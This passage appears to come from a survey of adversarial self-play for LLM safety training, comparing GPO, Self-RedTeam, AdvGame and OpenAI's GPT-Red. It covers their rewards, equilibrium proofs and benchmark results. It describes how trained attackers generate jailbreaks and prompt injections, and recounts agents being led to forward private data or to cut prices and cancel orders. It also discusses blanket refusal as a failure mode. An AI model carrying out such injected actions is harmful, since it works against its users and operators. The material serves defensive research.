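Here $\bar r_\theta(x)$ is the average of $r(x,y)$ over the defender's responses $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the probability, according to a safety classifier, that the response is safe. The term $d(x)$ measures diversity and is high when a prompt differs from those the attacker wrote before. It averages a comparison of wording, based on shared runs of words, and a comparison of meaning, based on the similarity of sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about). The defender can't affect $d(x)$, so it trains only for safe responses, while the attacker gains from both unsafe responses and novel prompts.

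The two players take turns training with PPO. The defender trains for 200 steps against a frozen attacker, then the attacker trains for 400 steps against a frozen defender. A KL penalty keeps each player close to its own version from the previous round. This slows change within each round but, unlike a penalty tied to a frozen copy of the starting model, doesn't limit how far a player can move over many rounds.

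The attacker first learns to paraphrase by training on 20,000 rewrites of prompts that human red-teamers wrote for Anthropic. During the game, it rewrites existing harmful prompts. Both players are Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters.

Zheng and colleagues tested the defender on three collections of harmful prompts and on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

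| Training | Anthropic red-team prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Salad-Bench jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 30.18 | 34.22 | 37.50 | 23.44 |
| RLHF | 10.89 | 8.28 | 24.06 | 16.67 |
| GPO without diversity | 9.27 | 7.81 | 21.88 | 15.36 |
| GPO with diversity | 4.54 | 3.44 | 14.37 | 10.42 |

These figures are mainly of historical interest now, but the difference between the last two rows still matters. The diversity term accounts for between three quarters and nine tenths of GPO's gain over RLHF. Without it, the gain is about three prompts out of 700 on BeaverTails and seven or eight out of 360 on ToxicChat, which could easily be noise. In one example, the attacker without the diversity term turned two unrelated seed prompts into almost the same request.

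The table doesn't show how much of the improvement required a game, because it has no row for a defender trained against diverse attacks from an attacker that wasn't adapting to it. The evidence for the game is stronger on the attacker's side. When Zheng and colleagues tested the attackers on three other models, the attacker trained by GPO with diversity succeeded 48.6% of the time on the Anthropic prompts, compared with 33.6% for an attacker trained with the same diversity term against a static opponent.

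The experiments also measure only safety. A defender that refused every prompt would have scored perfectly.

### Why the averaged policies approach equilibrium

Zheng and colleagues prove that an idealized GPO approaches a Nash equilibrium. Write $J(\theta,\phi)$ for the objective above. The distance of a pair of policies from equilibrium is the most that the two players could gain, in total, by each switching to a best response:

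$$\text{Gap}(\theta,\phi) = \max_{\theta'} J(\theta',\phi) - \min_{\phi'} J(\theta,\phi').$$

After $T$ rounds, the gap for the players' average policies is at most of order $T^{-1/2}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

The proof uses the form of the updates. In each round, the defender's exact solution is the formula for $\pi^*$ from ordinary preference training, with the defender's previous version as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The attacker's update to its prompts has the same form, with the sign reversed. By a standard result, a player who updates this way, with the penalty strength $\beta$ growing in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, falls behind the best fixed policy in hindsight by a total of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round is of order $T^{-1/2}$. Because $J$ is linear in each player's policy, the two average shortfalls add up to the gap for the averaged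 policies.

The theorem assumes that each player solves its problem exactly in every round, and that the result is an average over the models from all rounds. GPO instead takes a few hundred gradient steps per turn and keeps the last model. The constants are also large. The proof bounds the defender's share of the gap by $\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{Y}|/T}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses and $T$ is the number of rounds. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the experiments' limit of 512 tokens per response, $\log|\mathcal{Y}|$ is about 5,300. Guaranteeing a share below 0.1 would take roughly a million rounds.

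A bigger limitation is that the attacker has almost no role in the defender's half of the proof. The idealized defender has separate probabilities for each prompt, and its update on a prompt depends only on the rewards of the responses to that prompt. As in ordinary preference training, how often the attacker plays a prompt makes no difference, as long as it plays it at all. The theorem therefore shows that the game converges, but it gives no reason to expect a learning attacker to produce a safer defender than a fixed attacker that covers every prompt. That advantage has to come from the limits of real networks and training budgets.

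The theory explains why diversity matters so much. Without a reward for variety, the attacker ends up putting all its probability on the single prompt that draws the worst response. Zheng and colleagues show that adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many prompts, avoids this collapse and keeps the same $T^{-1/2}$ guarantee.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

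In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues use one model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. This saves memory, and they also want the model to find and correct its own blind spots. Both roles learn at the same time instead of taking turns, so a new attack can affect the defender in the same update.

Each game starts from a seed prompt, either harmful or benign. The attacker rewrites a harmful seed to make its intent less obvious, and rewrites a benign seed to look suspicious but stay harmless, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The 26,000 seeds are half harmful and half benign, and half of each kind go to the defender unchanged.

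The attacker and defender each write private reasoning before their public text. The opponent and the judge see only the public text, so the attacker can plan without revealing its plan. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reasoning greatly reduced over-refusal in pure self-play. The model answered 85.2% of suspicious-looking harmless prompts when it was trained with the reasoning, compared with 52.8% without it. The reasoning made little difference on Qwen2.5-14B.

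The judge is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier. It labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Four reward terms come from these labels.

- **Harm.** The defender earns $h$ for a harmless response and loses $h$ for a harmful one. The attacker gets the opposite.
- **Refusal.** The defender earns $f$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses $f$ for the reverse. Again the attacker gets the opposite.
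- **Format.** Either role earns a bonus for separating its reasoning from its public text correctly, and pays a penalty otherwise.
- **Faithfulness.** The attacker earns a bonus if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label, harmful or benign, as the seed, and pays a penalty if not.

Only the first two terms are zero-sum. Together they give the defender these payoffs:

| Prompt | Response | Defender's payoff |
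|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h+f$ |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | $h-f$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-h-f$ |
| Benign | Harmless answer | $h+f$ |
| Benign | Refusal | $h-f$ |
| Benign | Harmful answer | $f-h$ |

If every seed were harmful, a defender could earn the maximum, $h+f$, in every game by refusing everything without reading the prompts. With half the prompts benign, blanket refusal earns only $h$ on average, while a defender that can tell the two kinds apart still earns $h+f$. The attacker is also rewarded for making harmless prompts look bad enough to refuse, so the defender has to judge prompts by what they ask for, not by their tone. The faithfulness term stops the attacker from turning benign seeds into harmful prompts, which would restore the incentive to refuse everything.

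The table also shows that the defender's best possible reward is $h+f$ for every prompt, harmful or benign. A prompt that minimizes the reward therefore also maximizes the defender's regret. For the zero-sum terms, Self-RedTeam's attacker has the same objective as a generator that maximizes regret, but it doesn't need an estimate of the best achievable reward.

### Normalizing each role separately

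Training one model on opposite rewards takes some care. Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, an algorithm that works without a critic, and standardizes advantages within each role:

$$\hat{A}_P = \frac{A_P - \mathrm{mean}(A_P)}{\mathrm{std}(A_P)}, \qquad P \in \{\text{attacker},\, \text{defender}\}.$$

Suppose the defender wins nine games out of ten and each game is worth 1 or −1. If the two roles shared a mean and standard deviation, the mean would be 0, and every attacker loss would count as −1 and every attacker win as +1. Nine attacks in ten would push the model away from what it had just written, and the rare success would count no more than each failure. With separate normalization, an attacker's loss counts as only −0.33 and a win as +3, so the update concentrates on the attack that worked. Likewise, the defender's rare loss counts as −3. The offset from the shared mean would cancel out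 over infinitely many samples, but it adds a lot of noise in an ordinary batch. Liu and colleagues report that separate normalization was critical for getting a single model to learn both roles.

### Results for five models

The game reward doesn't preserve the quality of ordinary conversation. With self-play alone, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues' full system therefore adds supervised training on 30,000 harmless prompts, with answers that the original model wrote. This raised the win rate to 38.1% but weakened safety. Attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, rose from 27.2% to 37.2%.

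The next table gives percentages for each model before and after Self-RedTeam. The first two result columns show attack success on adversarial harmful prompts, and the third shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answers. "Abliterated" means someone had removed the model's tendency to refuse.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
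|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

Attack success falls substantially for all five models, although a control that trains only the defender on fixed prompts achieves part of the same reduction. The paper's headline cut of up to 95% is less representative because it matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests, where attack success fell from an already low 6.3% to 0.3%. The trained models still give harmful responses to between a fifth and a half of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts.

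The two Llama models lose 13.5% and 17.1% of their AlpacaEval win rates, which Liu and colleagues call modest. The Qwen models keep their win rates but do worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints. The share of prompts on which they met every constraint fell by between 5.9 and 8.5 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for Llama. The decline in instruction-following therefore affected more of the models than the AlpacaEval results suggest.

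Llama also had trouble playing the attacker, refusing to write an attack in about a quarter of its sampled rewrites, compared with about 0.1% for Qwen. This is one of the failures that lead Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) to reject both shared weights and zero-sum rewards in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) retested the released Qwen models with a different judge, as baselines for a rival method. For the 7-billion-parameter model, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 70.1% to 44.2%, much as Liu and colleagues had found. But on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks from the internet, it fell only from 32.7% to 32.3%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The benefit is real on most of the benchmarks, but its size varies between evaluations.

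### Why the defender is safe at equilibrium

GPO's theorem concerns whether the players reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that at any Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt, provided the judge gives −1 to any unsafe response, at least 0 to any safe one, and exactly 0 to a plain refusal.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt $x_0$. The attacker could play $x_0$ every time and give the defender a reward of −1. The attacker's equilibrium policy must do at least as well, so the defender's expected reward at equilibrium is −1. But the defender could do better by refusing everything and earning 0, so this was not an equilibrium.

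In this argument, the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. Language models sample their responses, so the same reasoning shows only that the expected reward on each prompt is at least 0. On a prompt the attacker never plays, a defender could meet that condition by giving a harmful answer half the time and a perfect answer, worth 1, the other half.

Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter notion, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never plays. Their proof treats each prompt separately. No mixture of responses can earn more than the single best response, so an optimal defender gives positive probability only to responses that tie for best. The best response is worth at least as much as a refusal, which is worth at least 0, so every response the defender might give is safe.

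This guarantee is stronger, but mostly by definition. If we assume the defender is optimal on every possible prompt, its safety follows whatever the attacker does. We still need to know whether training against an attacker brings a real model close to that condition.

### Testing the assumptions

The proof works if a refusal earns exactly 0, but the defender can then refuse everything in equilibrium. Suppose that for some harmful request no response beats a refusal. If the attacker plays only that request and the defender always refuses, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs in Self-RedTeam rule out this equilibrium. Against a defender that always refuses, the attacker would switch to benign prompts and cut the defender's payoff from $h+f$ to $h-f$, and the defender would then do better by answering them. However, these payoffs fit the theorem only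 if $h > f$. If the two are equal, a harmful answer to a benign prompt earns 0, the same as refusing it, so a payoff of 0 no longer means that the response was safe.

The proof also assumes that the attacker can play any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites seeds in a single message, is penalized (by a KL term) for drifting from the original model, and must preserve the seed's label. Liu and colleagues treat the format and faithfulness terms as constraints on the players and say that the theorem then applies "verbatim". It doesn't quite, because the constraints forbid both moves in the proof. An attacker that always plays $x_0$ ignores its benign seeds, and a defender that refuses everything breaks the rule against refusing benign prompts. The proof can be repaired if $x_0$ is harmful. The attacker then plays $x_0$ only when the seed is harmful, which the faithfulness check permits because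 it compares only labels, and the defender refuses only harmful prompts. But the guarantee still covers only the attacks that the constraints allow, which excludes attacks that build up over several turns.

"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge. If WildGuard misses some kind of harm, a defender whose responses cause that harm can still be at equilibrium. If WildGuard wrongly flags some harmless responses, the attacker is rewarded for prompts that elicit them. Liu and colleagues offer reasonable evidence that their measured gains are not just the result of such errors. The gains persist when they train with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and attack success also falls when unrelated judges score the attacks. This supports the benchmark results, but the theorem covers every possible prompt, so it guarantees actual safety only if the judge is right about all of them.

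The weakest assumption is that training reaches equilibrium. During training, the defender's responses became almost 100% harmless against its own attacker. At an equilibrium, no other attacker could do better, but all three automated attack methods that Liu and colleagues tried on the trained Qwen models did. PAIR and AutoDAN, which use single prompts as the game does, succeeded between 10.5% and 45.2% of the time. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, succeeded between 62% and 80% of the time. Those rates are about 31% lower on average than before training, but they show that the attacker used in training had stopped finding weaknesses that still existed.

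### The game at OpenAI's scale

Wallace and colleagues respond to that problem with a much stronger attacker. Their system, GPT-Red, mainly targets prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The attacker may edit one designated part of that material and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It earns a reward only if the attack succeeds and follows the rules. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. The original task serves the same purpose as Self-RedTeam's benign seeds, since a defender that refuses everything fails it. The task also makes many of the games not strictly zero-sum, because the defender can fail it even when the attacker achieves nothing.

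In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so GPT-Red trains against many defenders. Training GPT-Red used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a production GPT-5 model.

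OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its production model of mid-2026. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on that model succeeded in scenarios kept out of training. GPT-5.6 also withstood every attack in a set that human red-teamers wrote in 2025, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. On harder attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task, the share of attacks it resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

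These results support training on attacks from a co-trained attacker, but GPT-5.6 did not take part in the self-play. GPT-Red learned against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. For one of the tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. Those training attacks were again a fixed list, though self-play had produced them.

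## The view that attacker and defender should be separate models with different rewards

Paulus and colleagues at Meta agree that an attacker and a defender should train against each other. They object to Self-RedTeam's use of one set of weights for both roles, and to its giving the attacker the defender's game reward with the sign reversed. Their system, AdvGame, trains two models, each with its own reward. OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, also has its own weights and trains against many defenders.

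### The problem with a reversed reward

AdvGame's defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones. Deflecting means withholding what the user asked for while still engaging with the question, for example by offering safe information on a related subject. A judge model rates deflection from 0 to 10. Constructive redirections score 8 to 10, flat refusals score 3 to 5, and unreadable text and direct answers to the harmful request both score 0 to 2.

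If the attacker were rewarded with the negative of this score, it would gain as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer. Paulus and colleagues argue that this would make the attacker's task too easy, so training would not come close to the game's equilibrium and the defender would not become robust.

They therefore swap the rewards instead of negating them. Let $D$ be the deflection score of a response and $C$ the score for complying with the original request. Then

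$$R_{\text{def}} = \begin{cases} D & \text{harmful seed}\\ C & \text{benign seed}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{att}} = \begin{cases} C & \text{harmful seed}\\ D & \text{benign seed.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker now has to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. These invented scores show the difference for a harmful seed:

| Defender's response | $D$ | $C$ | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward if swapped |
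|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive redirection | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Flat refusal | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Full harmful answer | 1 | 9 | −1 | 9 |

With swapped rewards, both players do badly when the response is gibberish, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

This objection applies fully to a zero-sum version of AdvGame but only partly to Self-RedTeam, whose rewards come from a different kind of judge. That judge, WildGuard, labels only harm and refusal. Suppose it labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. If the prompt is benign, the defender then earns its full payoff, $h+f$, and the attacker gains nothing. If the prompt is harmful, the defender earns $h-f$ instead of the $h+f$ it would get for refusing, so the attacker does gain, but less than it would from a harmful answer. A different weakness of Self-RedTeam's payoffs is that the defender loses nothing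 by answering a benign prompt with gibberish, so something else, such as the KL penalty or the extra supervised training, has to keep its answers useful.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) takes the opposite position and trains one model in both roles with zero-sum rewards. It argues that these rewards stabilize self-play and rule out degenerate solutions in which both objectives improve at once. Such solutions are a greater concern with one shared model than with two, because a model that plays both sides could in principle learn to cooperate with itself. Constant-sum rewards remove any benefit from doing so. Two separate models have no shared weights through which to coordinate, although they could still drift into behavior that raises both their rewards.

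### Whether one model can play both roles

Paulus and colleagues also argue that sharing weights can entangle the two objectives, let updates for one role disturb the other, and narrow the range of attacks the model explores. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* describes this tension as a benefit because it forces the model to become both a creative attacker and a robust defender.

In theory, the attacker and defender can share a model without any loss, because a large enough network with different instructions for each role could represent any pair of policies. In practice, sharing has a drawback, which is clearest in Llama's refusals to write attacks because its safety training carried over into the attacker role. Liu and colleagues describe these refusals as a quirk of Llama.

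Using two models is a simple way around attacker refusals, because the attacker can start without the tendency to refuse while the defender starts with it, which is impossible with a single model. For their Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues used the abliterated version as the attacker and the ordinary version as the defender. When Liu and colleagues began from the abliterated Llama, attacker refusals fell from 25.3% to 7.2%, but the trained defender refused more of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts than the ordinary Llama did.

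Paulus and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is "necessarily" unsafe as a defender. This claim goes too far unless writing an attack is itself the harm, because a model could write a harmful question well and still refuse to answer it. But when one model plays both roles, the weights that people download or use retain the attack-writing skill. Liu and colleagues accept that their models need extra protection for this reason, and suggest a system prompt telling the model to refuse attack-writing instructions, a separate safety classifier, and terms that people must agree to before downloading the weights. OpenAI avoids the problem by keeping GPT-Red internal.

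The main argument for a single model is that it needs fewer computing resources. Liu and colleagues point out that a second model would either double the memory needed or require constantly moving weights on and off the GPUs, which would put the method out of reach of many researchers. A separate attacker would also defeat their aim of having the model discover its own blind spots.

### AdvGame step by step

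The seeds are plain harmful and benign requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. For each seed, AdvGame does the following.

1. The attacker sees the seed and its label, harmful or benign, and writes two rewrites. It tries to get an answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a benign one.
2. A faithfulness judge checks whether each rewrite keeps the seed's intent.
3. The defender writes two responses to each faithful rewrite. It doesn't see the seed or the label.
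4. A judge compares the two responses to each rewrite. If the seed is harmful, the better deflection wins. If it is benign, the more compliant response wins.
5. Another judge compares the two rewrites by looking at the defender's winning response to each, and applies the opposite criterion. If only one rewrite is faithful, it wins automatically. If neither is faithful, AdvGame skips the seed.
6. Both models train on their winning and losing texts with DPO.
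7. AdvGame updates a running average of each model's weights, and the averaged models write the next batch.

One seed can therefore produce two training pairs for the defender and one for the attacker.

For example, a harmful seed might have two faithful rewrites, A and B. The defender's responses to A are a good redirection and a partial answer, so it trains toward the redirection. Both of its responses to B comply to some degree, and it trains toward the one that complies less. The attacker's judge then compares the redirection with the less compliant response to B. The response to B still complies more than the redirection, so B wins and the attacker trains toward it. An attack has to work against the better of the defender's two responses, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. Paulus and colleagues report that this produced a slightly better defender than the alternative.

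Each set of experiments uses one language model for all the judging roles, with different instructions for each role. The judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the Qwen experiments and an abliterated 70-billion-parameter Llama in the Llama experiments. It reads two responses side by side, explains its reasoning and scores both, and the response with the higher score wins. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models are better at picking a winner than at giving consistent scores to single responses.

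AdvGame trains the attacker with the ordinary DPO loss, treating the attacker's rewrites as the responses and the seed with its label as the prompt. The loss compares the attacker with a frozen copy of its starting version, which keeps the attacker close to readable language, so the defender trains only against attacks that a person could read.

The derivation behind this loss is less exact than it is for responses, because how good an attack is depends on the defender's responses, which vary from sample to sample. Paulus and colleagues average the log-odds that one attack beats another, but training on sampled winners averages the probabilities instead, so AdvGame's loss only approximates the one in the derivation. Suppose one attack beats another 99% of the time for half of the possible responses and 50% of the time for the other half. The average probability is about 75%, while averaging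 the log-odds and converting back gives about 91%.

Paulus and colleagues also show that an idealized version of the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. If the defender can set its probabilities separately for every input, the KL penalty gives it a single best policy for each prompt, whatever the attacker does. The attacker then has a single best policy against that defender.

In this argument, the defender's best response depends on the seed and its label, but the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from either a harmful or a benign seed, the best response would depend on how often the attacker used it for each kind of seed. A perfect faithfulness judge would mostly prevent this, since one prompt can hardly preserve both a harmful and a benign intent. With an imperfect judge, the uniqueness result need not hold.

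### Results on Qwen and Llama

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. All figures are percentages. The first four result columns show attack success rates, so lower is better. WildGuardTest is another set of adversarial harmful requests. The fifth result column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that the model answers. GPT-4o judged whether responses in the safety tests were harmful.

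| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 29.7 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 9.8 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
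| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 2.1 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame is much safer than Self-RedTeam on all four safety tests and scores higher on Arena-Hard, but it refuses a few more harmless prompts. The Llama results are more mixed. AdvGame does best on three of the safety tests but does worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN, and it answers only seven in ten of the harmless prompts that look suspicious.

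AdvGame's advantage on Qwen holds against attackers that adapt to the model under test. PAIR succeeded on 7.2% of HarmBench requests against the AdvGame model and 37.2% against the Self-RedTeam model. TAP, a related method, succeeded on 10.0% and 40.3%. AdvGame was no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which produces unreadable strings and succeeded on 25.3% of requests against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. This fits the training, which covered only readable attacks.

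Some of AdvGame's advantage, however, could come from differences in compute and judge size rather than the design of the game. Each AdvGame run had up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, whereas Self-RedTeam's runs typically took two to four hours on four. If AdvGame used its full budget, it had roughly 50 to 100 times as much compute. Its judge for Qwen was also more than four times the size of WildGuard.

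Using separate models is also not enough by itself to make a defender both safe and useful. Paulus and colleagues tested LifelongSA, an earlier method that also uses two models but alternates between training the attacker and the defender. Its Llama defender let through 0.1% of WildJailbreak attacks and 0.7% of DAN attacks, but it answered only 11.2% of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious and won 4.4% of Arena-Hard comparisons.

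### The losses on Llama

When Paulus and colleagues re-tested Self-RedTeam, it cut Llama's win rate from 29.9% to 13.1% on AlpacaEval and from 33.6% to 13.6% on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues had reported a much smaller fall on AlpacaEval, from 24.7% to 21.4%, or to 17.7% without the supervised training on harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama model using the public code, but for Qwen they tested the weights Liu and colleagues had released.

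The Self-RedTeam Llama in the re-test may have been trained from the abliterated model. It scored 64.8% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, compared with 69.3% for the original Llama and 65.5% for the abliterated one. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it scored 60.9%, compared with 71.7% and 59.8%. Liu and colleagues found almost no change on MMLU after training, from 68.0% to 67.6%. Starting from the abliterated model would explain the re-test scores, and would mean that abliteration caused part of the loss. It wouldn't explain all of it, since the abliterated Llama's win rates of 27.2% on AlpacaEval and 24.1% on Arena-Hard were about twice those of the Self-RedTeam version.

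AdvGame training reduced the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that Llama answered from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write enough of the difficult harmless prompts that teach a defender to distinguish them from attacks. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts merely contain alarming words, the share that the model answered rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so the problem seems limited to harmless prompts built like attacks.

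A stronger attacker might help, but it may not be necessary. After extra supervised training on harmless prompts, Liu and colleagues' Llama answered 93.6% of the same type of prompt. Paulus and colleagues mention a similar remedy, adding varied harmless prompts that look like attacks, but say they left it out to study the game on its own.

### How much depends on averaging the weights

AdvGame samples both attacks and responses from averaged copies of the models, not the current ones. The decay rate is 0.95, which normally means that each step keeps 95% of the old average and adds 5% of the current weights. The copies then mostly reflect the last few dozen steps. (The paper's formula assigns the two percentages the other way round, which would leave almost no averaging.)

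The following results are for Qwen. The GRPO variant keeps the separate models and swapped rewards but has the judge score responses individually.

| Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| AdvGame without averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO variant | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |
| GRPO variant with averaging | 33.6 | 55.6 | 63.7 | 56.4 |
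| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 52.2 |

Without averaging, AdvGame is less safe than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though it has separate models, swapped rewards and a judge that compares pairs. Removing the averaging worsened results on all three safety tests more than freezing the attacker or scoring responses one at a time did.

Paulus and colleagues never change only the sharing of weights or only the sign of the reward, which weakens the evidence for their two starting principles. Their GRPO variant comes closest to testing the two together. It beats Self-RedTeam by 1.9 points on HarmBench, 4.6 on DAN and 18.8 on WildJailbreak, but it also used a larger judge and a different training algorithm. On Llama, the variant was safer than Self-RedTeam on all three tests but answered only 45.6% of the harmless prompts that look suspicious, compared with 72.8% for Self-RedTeam.

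Paulus and colleagues suggest that, without averaging, the models overfit to recent changes. This is plausible because each player's data depend on an opponent that is also changing, and an averaged opponent changes more slowly. They took the idea from Nash-MD, a method for symmetric games in which each new policy trains against a blend of its latest version and the starting model. Averaging is also loosely related to GPO's theorem, which applies to the average of the policies over all rounds, not to the last one. AdvGame returns the averaged models, so some of the benefit may come from averaging the final weights rather than from steadier training.

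Averaging has the opposite effect with GRPO, making Qwen less safe on HarmBench and DAN than it was before training. This is consistent with the fact that GRPO relies on responses from the current model and DPO doesn't. Paulus and colleagues say better settings or rewards might improve their GRPO results. *Learning to Attack and Defend* supports this, reporting that GRPO can train both players effectively when combined with more detailed rewards, separate normalization and a staged curriculum, though the attacks tend to lose variety.

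### GPT-Red's training loop

Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Because its many defenders resist different attacks, GPT-Red has to find each one's weaknesses. In one early run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one defender often failed against others.

Suppose the defender's task is to find a delivery date in a mailbox. One round of training works like this.

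1. The system picks a task, a starting set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of one email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender forward a private document. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the email.
3. GPT-Red writes drafts and tests them on the defender. It can see what the defender does, and often also how probable the defender found each piece of its own output.
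4. GPT-Red submits a final version. Checks reject it, with a reward of zero, if it breaks the rules.
5. The system puts a valid attack into the email and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender forwards the document. The defender earns one if it resists and finds the delivery date.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models. The test drafts don't count.

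OpenAI built most of these tasks by converting its models' ordinary training tasks, including web browsing, email, calls to outside software and programming, so the defenders learn to resist attacks on the kinds of work they normally do. Some tasks involve images, such as screenshots or scanned documents. The training also includes some of GPT-5.5's ordinary tasks so that GPT-Red keeps its general abilities, such as following instructions.

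### Validity checks and rewards

A real attacker can post a comment on a web page but can't rewrite the browser's software. If GPT-Red could edit anything, it would learn to win with changes that a real attacker couldn't make, so it may change only one response from an outside tool or a set of unprivileged files. Automatic checks by programs and language models reject attacks that break this limit, exceed a set length or don't fit the expected format. When an attack replaces an image, the new image must preserve the information the original task needs, so that the defender can still complete it. PAIRED addressed the same problem of impossible tasks in mazes by measuring regret.

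GPT-Red is also trained to draw out harmful answers in ordinary conversation. A grader compares the defender's response with the most harmful answer the defender could have given. One further filter rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a superficial change such as translation, and another rejects prompts that don't look like something a user might write.

The rewards fit different sides of the zero-sum dispute in different settings. In ordinary conversation, the attacker tries to raise the harm score and the defender tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum apart from the filters. When the attack sits in an email or web page, the attacker earns a reward only for achieving its specific goal, so it gets nothing for gibberish, much as in AdvGame.

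A third type of task gives the defender rules from the developer and lets the attacker write a lower-priority message. The rewards are often symmetric, and in some of these tasks the attacker wins if the defender breaks any rule. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers commonly won by exploiting ambiguous rules or tasks that language models tend to get wrong. Paulus and colleagues had a similar fear, that an attacker rewarded for any failure will often find failures that have little to do with safety. Such rewards can still be useful, since GPT-Red found serious attacks of this type, but the results need closer inspection.

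### How strong GPT-Red became

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition in which people tried to attack AI agents. According to OpenAI's announcement, published with the paper by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

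GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practicing on a simulation. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

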